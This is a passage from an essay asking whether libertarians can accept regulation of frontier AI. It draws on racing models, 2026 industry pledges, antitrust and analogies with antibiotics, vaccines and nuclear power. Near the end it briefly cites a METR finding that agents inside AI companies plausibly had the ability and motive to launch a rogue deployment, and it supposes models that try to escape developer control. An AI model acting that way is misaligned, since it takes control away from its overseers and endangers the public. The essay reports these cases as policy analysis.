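Competition normally protects the public from powerful companies, but these models suggest it makes this danger worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

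When more than a certain number of firms compete, the expected value of winning becomes negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate", according to an account by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). Tan makes a similar argument based on different reasoning.

The same threshold affects what governments should do about computing power. Giving each firm more computing power always speeds up development. This increases the danger when there are many firms, but can reduce it when there are few, because they spend part of the added computing power on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger in an industry of two or three companies.

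Gan's result on the number of companies is less firm than it looks in the table, which is based on the assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many companies there are. If each new company instead adds its own danger, each may choose to go slower as the field grows. But the total danger still rises with every company added, at least in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five companies.

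Taken literally, these models imply that a monopoly would be better than competition. That should worry libertarians and most other people, because a single company controlling the world's most powerful technology would be dangerous in ways that neither model includes.

### Can customers and employees slow a company down?

Supporters of markets have particular reason to take this problem seriously, because the self-interest of buyers and sellers does not solve it. Adam Smith explained that we get our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. This works because the person who pays for the bread also eats it. But a customer who picks a weaker model from a more careful company bears all the inconvenience and gets almost none of the added safety from a global catastrophe, because that benefit is spread across everyone. So even if all customers would prefer a slower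 industry, each might still buy the strongest model.

Employees are in a similar position. An engineer who resigns in protest slows the company only to the extent that the replacement is less productive. The work could therefore continue at full speed even if everyone involved were willing to give up income for a safer world. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to coordinate a slowdown across all frontier AI development.

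Chief executives have more power than engineers, but some who fear a catastrophe keep putting money into more capable models. One reason is that investors can take their money elsewhere. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The warning might have deterred a buyer who expected to bear the whole risk, but refusing the shares does not make an investor any safer from the catastrophe.

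The best reply is that safety attracts customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's plan from the beginning as a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be the most careful. This competition works for dangers that customers notice. A company whose agents delete customers' files will lose business, and the research that prevents such failures may also help with larger dangers. Competition works less well when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. By September 2026 Amodei had come to think that the industry had to slow down as well as invest in precautions.

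### What the companies did in 2026

Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that Amodei published that essay on a Saturday and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by the evening. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells them their chips, had dissented two days earlier. Parekh describes the companies as asking the government to enforce the slowdown on everyone. The racing models predict this, since each company gains from a limit only if it also binds the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore see no need to attribute such requests purely to public spirit. A sceptic might suspect that the leaders also hope to burden smaller rivals.

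The government's answer came on 29 September, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document asks each company for four layers of protection:

1. internal controls on its models
2. a team that checks the controls
3. an outside auditor
4. an independent board committee

President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Basu reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

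The accord sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. Its audits could still lead companies to do more safety research. If all three raised the share of their computing power used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though they would use some of the added safety to race faster. Gan treats this as a modest gain, since a common rule with the same amount of safety research would lower the chance to 4.1%. But it would be well worth having, because it is most of the reduction that a common rule with a one-year limit on delay achieves when safety research stays at 5%. The accord, however, doesn't require companies to increase their safety research at all. Nor does it require them to publish what the auditors find, which might have helped rivals trust one another.

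Anthropic went further on its own, announcing at the end of November that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay counts against the most pessimistic version of the racing argument, in which no company ever chooses to slow down. But part of its purpose was to stop thieves from copying the model, which a company has selfish reasons to do.

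The delay may have hurt Anthropic considerably while doing little for anyone else. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In the group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay announcing the delay as a step in the right direction, but argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, probably with China's cooperation.

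Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this hopelessly inadequate and compared it to easing off the accelerator in thick fog near the Grand Canyon instead of stopping. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei proposed for the industry would delay it by about four months. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is nearly as good.

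These estimates come from models with debatable assumptions of their own, but they fit what Gan finds for a company that holds back alone. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the same limit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also expect rivals to slow down when one firm makes a believable commitment, so voluntary restraint can help. In Gan's model, though, rivals respond to modest restraint by speeding up if the prize for winning is small compared with what a company keeps either way.

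Accidents have had some effect too. Tan predicted that limited disasters would not deter the race, because the prize for winning would remain. OpenAI's halt after its September containment failure suggests that the prediction was too strong, but the halt lasted only eleven days.

### Could the companies make a deal?

If one company's restraint does so little, the obvious private solution is for all of them to agree to limit the danger together. There are only a few frontier developers, and their leaders know one another, so bargaining should be easy. Coase's argument for private bargaining looks more promising here than almost anywhere else in the debate.

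Antitrust law is one obstacle to a private agreement among AI companies. On 18 September, six days after the leaders' public show of agreement, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Supporting the same policy is very different from making a secret deal, and the suit may well fail. But it gives every company's lawyers a reason to discourage the talks that a private agreement would require.

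A libertarian can fairly object that the state blocks a private solution and then cites its absence as a reason to regulate. Antitrust law itself restricts voluntary agreements, and the simplest remedy might be to lift it for safety agreements. Gan notes that American competition authorities already judge joint ventures and technical standards case by case, and argues that they could treat a limit on the pace of research differently from an agreement on prices.

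But lifting the restriction would not be enough. Each company would gain by secretly speeding up while the others kept their word, so somebody would have to inspect all of them and punish cheating. A new company could also stay out of the agreement and take the lead. Adam Smith warned that when people of the same trade meet, the conversation tends to end in "a conspiracy against the public". Companies allowed to discuss slowing AI development would also have many chances to agree on prices.

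Even in an honest agreement, the companies would weigh their own losses against their own profits, so they might settle on a pace that suited them but was far too fast for everyone else. The agreement would reflect everyone's interests only if the other eight billion people were also part of the bargain.

The people at risk can't simply pay AI companies to stop. Collecting $1.25 from each person would be costly, and paying one company would leave its rivals racing, so the public would have to buy out every developer, including those that do not exist yet. The last company to sign could demand an enormous price, because without its signature the other payments would be largely wasted. Young children and people not yet born could not agree to any deal.

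A bargain would still be impossible if the public had a legal right to refuse the risk. Companies would need the consent of everyone they put at risk, so a single refusal would stop the project, even if the danger were tiny and the benefits vast. Because the two sides can't bargain, the law determines whether the project goes ahead as well as who pays whom. In Coase's example of a rancher and a farmer, who could bargain, it determined only who paid.

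## How far does AI development resemble antibiotic resistance and vaccination?

Public health policy has long dealt with harms that people cannot prevent by bargaining with those who cause them. A patient who takes an unnecessary antibiotic helps breed resistant bacteria that may kill someone in another country, and a parent who refuses a measles vaccine for a child may expose a neighbour's baby. Some libertarians accept rules in both cases. The question is whether their reasons also apply to a company that trains a frontier model.

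### What one course of antibiotics costs other people

An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria it reaches, but a few may carry genes that protect them. Those few then multiply without competition and can pass the genes on, even to other species. *The Economics of Antibiotic Resistance* (McDonnell, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which *E. coli* evolved within 11 days to survive 3,000 times the concentration of a drug that had previously killed them.

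Each course of treatment therefore helps one patient but makes the drug slightly less effective for everyone. McDonnell and colleagues call the stock of working antibiotics a common pool, meaning a limited supply that anyone can use and no one gains by conserving alone. The price of a course doesn't reflect this shared harm, so people use antibiotics where they do little or no good. Patients take them for colds, which antibiotics cannot cure because viruses cause them, and farmers use them to make animals grow a little faster.

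*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that resistance killed 1.14 million people in 2021 who would have lived if the usual drugs had worked on their infections. Resistant infections played a part in 4.71 million deaths in total, but many of those patients would have died even if the drugs had worked. The study forecasts 1.91 million deaths caused by resistance in 2050. The true numbers may be higher. Gavi's *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths* describes a 2026 study of 10,000 patients in 19 Asian countries, in which resistance accounted for a far larger share of deaths from severe hospital infections than earlier models had suggested. A conference paper reported in CIDRAP's *Drug-resistant infections linked to $3.5 trillion in global economic losses in 2021* valued the healthy years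 lost to resistance that year at $835 billion, or about $106 for every person alive.

How much of this belongs to a single course? Michaelidis, Fine and colleagues (2016), in *The hidden societal cost of antibiotic resistance per antibiotic prescribed*, begin with the $41 billion a year that resistant infections cost American hospitals. They count 35% of it as extra cost compared with ordinary infections. They then assign 20% of the extra cost to human rather than animal use, and 80% of the human share to patients outside hospital, who receive 263 million prescriptions a year:

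$41 billion × 0.35 × 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 263 million = about $9 per prescription

More expensive drugs and hospital programmes to curb overuse add another $4, bringing the total to $13 per course. An average course of antibiotics cost $20, so a tax equal to the harm would raise the price by 65%. The $13 includes only medical costs, not the value of the lives lost.

Later studies estimate the cost of resistance in different ways. *Enumerating the economic cost of antimicrobial resistance per antibiotic consumed* (Shrestha, Cooper and colleagues, 2018) includes the work lost when people die early, but covers only five kinds of bacteria. *Cost-effectiveness of biofire assay for respiratory infection testing* (Oppong, Gill and Roy, 2026) starts from a forecast that resistance will cost the world economy $100 trillion over 35 years. It divides the annual loss by about 8 billion annual prescriptions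 and attributes 37% of the result to human use.

| Estimate | What it counts | Cost to others per course |
|---|---|---|
| Michaelidis and colleagues | US medical costs | $13 (range $3 to $95) |
| Shrestha and colleagues | US medical costs and lost work, for five kinds of bacteria | $1.70 to $18.60, depending on the drug |
| Oppong and colleagues | Part of a forecast loss to the world economy | £106, or about $132 |

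The highest of these figures is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Oppong and colleagues say researchers have not agreed on a method. So even for a harm that kills more than a million people a year, economists can be fairly confident that the right Pigouvian tax is more than zero, but they can't say what it would be.

A rule may also do much less good than the size of the problem suggests. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer et al., 2026) estimates that if the world used 10% fewer antibiotics, resistance would kill 38,000 fewer people a year, or 0.5% of all deaths from bacterial disease. If people take 8 billion courses a year, they would have to give up about 21,000 courses to prevent one death. This is well worth doing if all 21,000 are for colds, but not if two or three of them would each have saved a life. The estimate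 comes from comparing countries, so the effect of an actual cut could be quite different.

### How a vaccine protects people who never had it

Vaccination has the opposite problem. Because part of the benefit goes to other people, too few people may choose it.

Epidemiologists use R0 for the number of people one sick person would infect, on average, if nobody were immune. For measles it is about 15. Now suppose that a share *v* of the population is immune and that everyone mixes evenly. The sick person still meets the same people but can infect only those who are not immune, so each case leads to R0 × (1 − *v*) new ones. An outbreak dies out if that number is below 1, which happens when

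*v* > 1 − 1/R0

The herd-immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune to stop a disease from spreading. It equals 1 − 1/R0, where R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles, with an R0 of 15, the threshold is about 93%. If 90% of people are immune, each case causes 1.5 more on average and the outbreak grows. If 95% are immune, each case causes 0.75 more, and ten infected travellers lead to about 40 cases in all before the outbreak ends. The threshold is much lower for less contagious diseases, such as 23% for an R0 of 1.3, roughly the figure for seasonal flu.

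In practice the required coverage is somewhat higher, because vaccines sometimes fail. Two doses of measles vaccine protect about 97% of people, so 96% have to receive them to make 93% immune. People also mix unevenly, so a town or school where many parents refuse vaccination can have an outbreak even when the country as a whole is above the threshold.

As more people get vaccinated against measles, the rest are less likely to catch it and have less reason to get the vaccine. Near the level of coverage that would protect everyone, the risk of infection is so low that a sore arm or an unfounded rumour can outweigh the vaccine's benefit to the person who receives it. If people consider only themselves, coverage will tend to stop short of that level.

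### An argument for antibiotic rules, addressed to libertarians

The philosopher Jonathan Anomaly has argued for years that people who believe in free markets should accept some regulation of antibiotics. Anomaly (2010), in *Combating Resistance*, begins with a harm the law should ignore. If you buy the last taco from a truck, the person behind you goes without, but has no claim against you and can offer to swap you a burrito for it. Someone with a resistant infection can't bargain like this, because the people whose antibiotic use bred the bacteria live all over the world, may have taken the drugs years ago, and don't know they contributed.

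John Stuart Mill held that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. It isn't obvious that this covers antibiotics, since a single course harms almost nobody. Anomaly therefore borrows the philosopher Gerald Gaus's principle that if many people's actions add up to a harm serious enough to justify limiting one person's liberty, the state should limit everyone's liberty in the same way. Anomaly concludes that people should pay in proportion to the antibiotics they use.

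In *Antibiotic Resistance and Collective Harms*, a guest post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Anomaly makes two main proposals. One is to require a prescription for antibiotics, whether they are for people or farm animals. Anomaly thinks antibiotics are probably the only drugs that should need one, because someone who overdoses on cocaine mainly harms himself. Yet many governments punish recreational drug use severely while letting shops sell antibiotics over the counter.

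The other proposal is a Pigouvian tax or, more modestly, a user fee. It would discourage people from taking antibiotics for trivial reasons, and the revenue could compensate victims or pay for research. Anomaly also supports a reward for new drugs, which The Regulatory Review's *The Culture of Antibiotics Regulation* (2021) describes. A company that developed a new antibiotic would receive a voucher extending its monopoly on another medicine.

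McDonnell and colleagues point out that some people should use fewer antibiotics and others should use more, and that willingness to pay is a poor guide to who should do which. A $13 fee may stop a poor woman with pneumonia from buying the drug, while a rich man with a cold will pay it without noticing. Anomaly replies that nobody, rich or poor, has a right to impose uncompensated harm on others, and that the state can help poor patients who might otherwise abandon a course halfway. That answers the charge of unfairness, but a fee that stops someone from getting a drug that would save her life has still failed at its purpose. Prescriptions are better at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from those with colds, provided that doctors refuse when they should. Vets in Denmark apparently did not always refuse. After the country banned unprescribed growth promoters for farm animals in 1999,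 prescribed use more than doubled and made up for most of the reduction, according to *The path of least resistance*, a paper on user fees for farmers.

Friedman, in *Antibiotic Resistance, Externalities, A Market Solution?*, suggests that the market can partly solve the problem on its own if one company holds the patent on a drug and resistance to that drug doesn't extend to other drugs. Every dose the company sells makes its later doses less effective and so less valuable, which gives it a reason to charge more and sell less. As Friedman says, this incentive weakens as the patent nears its end. If a drug could stay useful for 40 years and the patent has 15 years left, the company will ignore most of the damage.

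Anomaly's 2019 article *How Should Antibiotics Be Regulated?*, published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, is milder and does not propose a fee. It recommends prescriptions, limits on farm use, public money for basic research, and better information for patients. Information can help because people who overuse antibiotics bear some of the harm themselves. The drugs kill friendly bacteria, which leaves patients open to a serious gut infection, and giving them repeatedly to young children may cause allergies. Someone who burns coal, by contrast, is hardly affected by his own smoke. Anomaly doubts that information will be enough, but governments can try it before stricter measures.

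Friedman's solution and better information both work less well for AI. Resistance ruins an antibiotic, so whoever owns the drug has a reason to prevent it, but the risk of a catastrophe does not make a chatbot less useful to its customers, even if they know about the risk.

### Where AI differs, and which way each difference cuts

Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, soon after the drug became available. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, compares early efforts to prevent resistance with current work on AI. In both cases people had to plan for an unfamiliar danger years before its effects, though Stewart finds that those working on antibiotics had more reliable feedback. Whether the economic argument for antibiotic rules also applies to AI is a separate question,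 and not all the differences between the two favour regulation.

The most important difference may be the number of people involved. Billions of patients each contribute imperceptibly to resistance, which is why Anomaly needed Gaus's principle. A single frontier developer might cause a catastrophe alone, so Mill's ordinary principle is enough. Half a dozen companies are also easier to inspect than every pharmacy and pig farm. This strengthens the case for regulating AI, at least while training a dangerous model remains expensive. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that attempts to keep AI in few hands are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and recommends building up defences throughout society instead. If thousands of groups could train such models, a rule aimed at a few companies would achieve little.

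Having so few developers also leaves less room for exceptions. Measles will still die out if up to 4% of a population goes without the vaccine, which is why a government can excuse people with religious objections. But five careful AI companies don't protect the world from a careless sixth, so a common rule has to cover every developer. That standard is hard to meet, since a reckless developer abroad could undo much of the rule's benefit.

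The evidence of harm is weaker for AI than for antibiotic resistance, because resistance already kills people every year, while an AI catastrophe is a forecast. Forecasts can be badly wrong, even for a well-understood danger. McDonnell and colleagues cite a 2014 review's forecast that antibiotic resistance would kill an extra 7.5 million people a year by 2050. That is about four times as many as Naghavi and colleagues now expect it to kill directly, but close to their forecast of 8.22 million deaths in which resistance plays some part.

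Fleming had no death toll to cite either when he warned about antibiotic resistance. His warning, which Asimov Press' *Antibiotics Are an Economic Failure* quotes, was based on laboratory microbes that became resistant when they received too little penicillin to kill them. That evidence would have justified requiring prescriptions in 1945, but not banning penicillin. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are similar evidence, because they show on a small scale something that could be far worse on a large one. Weak evidence is a good argument against a tax, because nobody knows how high to set it, but a much weaker argument against requiring companies to test their models, because testing would improve the evidence.

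How quickly a danger develops determines whether a government can wait. Resistance builds up over decades, so officials can introduce a modest fee, watch what happens and adjust it. If AI systems became dangerous within months, the first clear proof of harm might come too late to act on, and the law would have to come earlier. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject such "fast takeoff" scenarios, and if they are right, this argument for early regulation is much weaker. But governments may not respond even when a danger develops slowly. Eighty years after Fleming's warning, nearly nine in ten countries have a national plan against resistance, but only 42 countries fund, carry out and monitor theirs, according to The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026).

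Antibiotic resistance is partly reversible. When doctors stop using a drug, resistant strains usually become less common, though they seldom vanish and can return quickly if use resumes. Chemists can also look for new drugs, although Asimov Press reports that 28 of the 38 major groups of antibiotics were found between the 1940s and the 1970s. Human extinction caused by AI, by contrast, would be permanent, and a loss of control over AI might be too. This strengthens the case for caution, because a government can lift a delay later but cannot undo a fatal mistake.

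Delay can also do irreversible harm by letting people die. McDonnell and colleagues report that infectious diseases killed 283 of every 100,000 Americans a year in the late 1930s, before penicillin, and 36 by 1980. Better hygiene and vaccines account for part of the decline, but a law strict enough to prevent all resistance would have kept antibiotics out of hospitals and caused far more deaths than it prevented. An AI law could do the same if advanced AI turned out to be as useful as penicillin.

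Two further differences concern liberty, where vaccination is the best comparison. A vaccine mandate makes a person accept an injection, whereas an AI rule stops a company from running certain computations or sets conditions on them. Anomaly says libertarians should worry about antibiotics for the same reasons that lead some of them, including Jason Brennan and Jessica Flanigan, to support certain vaccine mandates. Other libertarians dispute those mandates. Anyone who accepts compulsory vaccination should find a limit on data centres easier to accept. People who reject compulsory vaccination because they own their bodies can't defend a data centre for that reason, although they may still object that the company owns its computers.

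Someone who refuses a measles vaccine may pass the disease on, but he didn't create it, and the state is asking him to take a step to protect others. An AI developer creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Many libertarians think the state has far more right to stop people from causing harm than to make them prevent it, so for them this difference strengthens the case for regulating AI.

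The developer's responsibility for harm is less clear when someone else misuses the model. If a terrorist uses it to design a weapon, the terrorist causes the deaths and the developer has at most made the attack easier. A developer may even claim to be preventing harm by beating a less careful rival, but the rival can claim the same, and the claim doesn't excuse either of them for endangering other people.

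### Is AI more like pollution or nuclear power?

Economists usually explain externalities with pollution, and *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* applies the same example to AI. The essay compares AI to pollution that some people think is beneficial, that will take effect at an unknown time, and that politicians do not understand. That is a fair description of the disagreement about AI, but such pollution has little in common with smoke. Nuclear power resembles AI more closely in most of the ways that affect what a law should do.

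| | Air pollution | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the danger | Millions of drivers and thousands of factories | Operators of a few hundred reactors | A handful of companies |
| Evidence of harm | Illness and deaths every year | A few serious accidents | Small incidents and forecasts |
| How the worst harm arrives | Over years | Within days | Disputed |
| Whether people can undo it | Mostly, once the smoke stops | Only over generations | Possibly not at all |

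Each ton of smoke does a little damage, so a government can tax each ton and let factories decide how much to cut. A nuclear reactor does its neighbours no harm on almost every day it runs, but an accident may contaminate a region. Taxing the reactor's electricity would do little to prevent an accident, because the risk depends on how carefully the operator runs it. Governments therefore inspect reactors and license them before they start. If AI's main danger is a rare disaster, a tax on every chatbot answer would likewise do little to prevent it.

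Pollution provides the more encouraging precedent for international cooperation. Anomaly credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly to its rules on trade. Members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out, but only after enough countries had joined for the threat to matter. This addressed both countries that hoped to benefit without complying and countries that feared complying alone. But the chemicals had substitutes that cost only slightly more. Anomaly thinks a treaty on antibiotics would be harder because they have no cheap substitute. A treaty on AI would face the same problem, since a company that gives up the most capable models has nothing equally good to sell.

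The comparison with nuclear power also has weaknesses. Engineers know in some detail how reactors can fail, reactors cannot copy themselves, and an operator gains little from starting one a month before a competitor. Critics of regulation can also argue that strict nuclear rules may have caused deaths by keeping coal plants open.

A nuclear weapons test resembles AI development more closely, because the harm can occur before anyone uses the product. In *Which Future?*, a talk about superintelligence, Nielsen (2026) describes the American test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers, who were some of the best physicists in the world and had a well-tested theory, expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused serious radiation exposure in more than a thousand people and killed some of them, though the number of deaths is disputed. AI developers have no comparably well-tested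 theory of what a much larger model will be able to do. That is a good reason to require a margin of safety before they train one, but it also means that no official can calculate how large the margin should be.

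## Do libertarian principles let the state restrict a risk before it causes harm?

A law that makes a company leave a margin of safety before it trains a model restricts people who have not yet hurt anyone. Rights-based libertarians find this hard to accept because the non-aggression principle permits force only in response to force or threats, and a company running computations on its own machines doesn't seem to be using either. The company may never harm anybody, but that doesn't settle whether the state may restrict it, since a man who fires a gun into a crowd may also miss everyone.

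### Driving and Russian roulette

The non-aggression principle doesn't settle which risks violate other people's rights. If every risk does, nobody may drive, because any driver might kill a pedestrian, and nobody may fly a plane over a house. But if a risk violates nobody's rights until it causes harm, a man is allowed to put one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, hold it to a stranger's head and pull the trigger, and five times out of six the state has no right to punish him. Almost no libertarian accepts either conclusion, so the line must lie somewhere in between.

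The libertarian David Friedman raised this problem in a chapter he added to *The Machinery of Freedom*. Most people would agree that the stranger may knock the revolver out of the man's hand. But if the revolver had a million chambers, the danger would be no greater than many that people impose on one another every day. Friedman found the same difficulty with tiny harms. Firing a powerful laser at a neighbour's front door violates his property rights, but if those rights are absolute, so does shining a torch at it. He thought libertarians could not settle such cases without looking at consequences.

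The philosopher Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that theories of natural property rights are too strict about pollution and too lax about risks that never turn into damage. They treat smoke that drifts onto someone's land as a trespass, however little damage it does. Taken literally, such a theory would have the odd result that a family could sue over soot from a data centre's generators, but not over a one in ten chance that the AI model running there will kill them.

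### Nozick's answer: forbid some risks and compensate the people restrained

The best-known libertarian treatment of risk is in the fourth chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick considered a rule under which an action violates someone's rights if the chance of harm multiplied by its size exceeds a fixed amount. Believers in natural rights hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the limit would presumably be a penny. If a life is worth $10 million, a one in a billion chance of killing someone already reaches that limit, and anyone who goes to work with flu probably exceeds it. Nozick could not see how the natural-rights tradition could decide in a principled way which risks violate rights.

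Instead he set out three things the law could do about a risky act.

| Legal response to a risky act | Applied to an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Forbid it and punish it, even if nobody comes to harm | Stops the project even if the model would have been safe |
| Permit it if the person compensates anyone who comes to harm | Fails in the worst case, when nobody is left to pay or collect |
| Permit it if the person compensates everyone exposed to the risk | Requires payments to eight billion people |

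Nozick thought that compensating everyone exposed to a risk was the fairest response but extremely cumbersome, and that compensating only those actually harmed was much cheaper to run. For risks of death, he leaned towards compensating everyone exposed, because nobody can compensate the dead. Whether AI developers could make such payments is a large, separate question.

His main reason for sometimes choosing the first response, an outright ban, was that some risks frighten even people who are never harmed. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 might think the neighbour lucky. But if a stranger announced that he might break your arm next month and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would spend the month afraid. Even if he fully compensated everyone he injured, the people he only frightened would get nothing. A warning that someone might borrow your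 car, with full compensation, would not cause this fear.

An AI catastrophe is much more like the broken arm than the borrowed car. But fear is a poor basis for a law, since people's fears track the news more closely than the danger, and anyone who wanted a ban could help justify it by frightening the public. Nozick added that fear matters only if the act would cross the boundary of someone's rights, and whether imposing a risk that may come to nothing does so is disputed.

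Nozick thought that people made safer by a ban should sometimes compensate those it restricts. Someone with epilepsy might drive all his life without hurting anyone, yet the law may forbid him to drive because nobody can tell in advance which drivers with epilepsy will crash. This is a serious disadvantage in a society that depends on cars, so Nozick thought the people who become safer should compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. But he thought that a person who stops someone from playing Russian roulette on him owes no compensation, and neither do neighbours who stop a factory owner from using a cheap but very dangerous manufacturing process.

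A frontier developer resembles the factory owner more than the epileptic. If the law stopped it from training one dangerous model, it could still sell its existing models and would lose only the extra profit from the dangerous one. The public would probably owe it no compensation under Nozick's principle. A small company would have a better claim if a badly written law kept it from building harmless models because officials could not tell them from dangerous ones.

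Nozick never finished this theory, and admitted that he was "not completely comfortable" using a principle whose details he had not worked out. Warren (2026) quotes this admission against him in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called his solution for risky acts that are not aggression "radically mistaken". The main gap is that Nozick could not explain why the law should allow trains. He observed that trains and mines may endanger passers-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette with enough chambers, and that people might allow trains and mines because they are valuable. But that is a judgement about welfare, and he conceded that deciding which risky activities are valuable enough seems to need a central authority.

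This concession helps the case for regulation. If rights do not settle how much risk is acceptable, some institution has to. Letting each developer decide for itself is one option, but an odd one to prefer. *The Poverty of Natural Rights Libertarianism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, argues similarly that natural rights leave so much of the law open that they are compatible with a much larger state than most of their defenders want.

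### Rothbard's demand for proof

Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted no state at all, thought Nozick had conceded far too much. Warren reports his 1977 reply that once people may use force against someone for "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". In *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard held that a threat justifies force only if it is "palpable, immediate, and direct" and someone has begun to carry it out. He also wanted courts, even in civil cases, to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a defendant's act had caused harm. By these standards, the state may not restrict AI development for fear of a catastrophe. Some libertarians of this kind also say that the state may not restrict planes for fear of a crash, and that people who worry about one can move somewhere safer.

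Nobody can escape a loss of control over AI by moving away, so that last reply does not apply here. Rothbard's wider position also depends on victims being able to sue afterwards. That works for a broken window and perhaps for a poisoned river, but not for a harm that kills everyone who would be involved in the case.

His requirement that a threat be immediate can still allow intervention well before the harm would occur. If a man lights a fuse that will take three days to reach the dynamite under a house, he has already begun his attack, and libertarians would let the owner stop him before the third day. Training an AI model is also an act, but nobody knows whether training a particular model will lead to harm.

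Rothbard's demand for proof is a serious objection here, because nobody can prove beyond a reasonable doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen. But it is possible to prove a risk without proving that the harm will occur. In the roulette case, nobody can prove that the gun will go off, but anyone can open the cylinder and see the bullet. A libertarian who thinks the stranger is entitled to knock the gun away therefore accepts proof of a risk as enough. For AI, the equivalent would be tests showing that a model can escape its developer's control and tends to try. METR's finding that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment falls some way short of such proof, but it is more than a vague fear.

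Another approach is to ask how carefully someone acted instead of how large the risk was. *Are There Any Environmental Rights?* (Lercher 2007) defends a right against negligent, reckless or intentional imposition of risk. This explains why a drunk driver violates other people's rights even if he gets home safely, while a careful driver does not. Negligence is hard to judge in AI because the field has no settled standard of care. Recklessness, which in law usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, may be easier to judge. Anthropic warned investors of catastrophic risks to humanity in its share prospectus, so it clearly knows of the risk, and the argument would be about whether it has a good enough reason to take it.

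### Brennan's argument for compulsory vaccination

The philosopher Jason Brennan (2016), in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination*, tried to show that libertarians can accept coercion against people who each add almost nothing to a danger. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The state may use force to stop people from wrongly harming others or exposing them to unacceptable risk, but not merely to promote the common good.
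2. A risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.
3. People who refuse vaccines together expose others to a serious risk that fails this test.
4. People have a duty, which the state may sometimes enforce, not to take part in an activity that is harmful collectively, even if their own contribution is negligible.
5. So the state may make people get vaccinated.

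The second premise comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It allows ordinary driving, because everyone may drive and nearly everyone benefits from roads, but it forbids planting a bomb with a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding. Brennan calls the fourth premise the clean hands principle and supports it with a thought experiment in which ten marksmen are about to shoot an innocent child. Each shot will be fatal by itself, all ten will hit at once, and you cannot stop them. They invite you to fire an eleventh shot. The child will die whatever you do, but it still seems wrong for you to join in and right for others to stop you by force.

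In a second story, aimed at libertarians in particular, a fascist party wants to censor websites and murder its opponents. It gives each job to a team with more members than the job needs, so that no individual's part makes any difference. A libertarian who rejects the clean hands principle seems to have no complaint against any member of the team.

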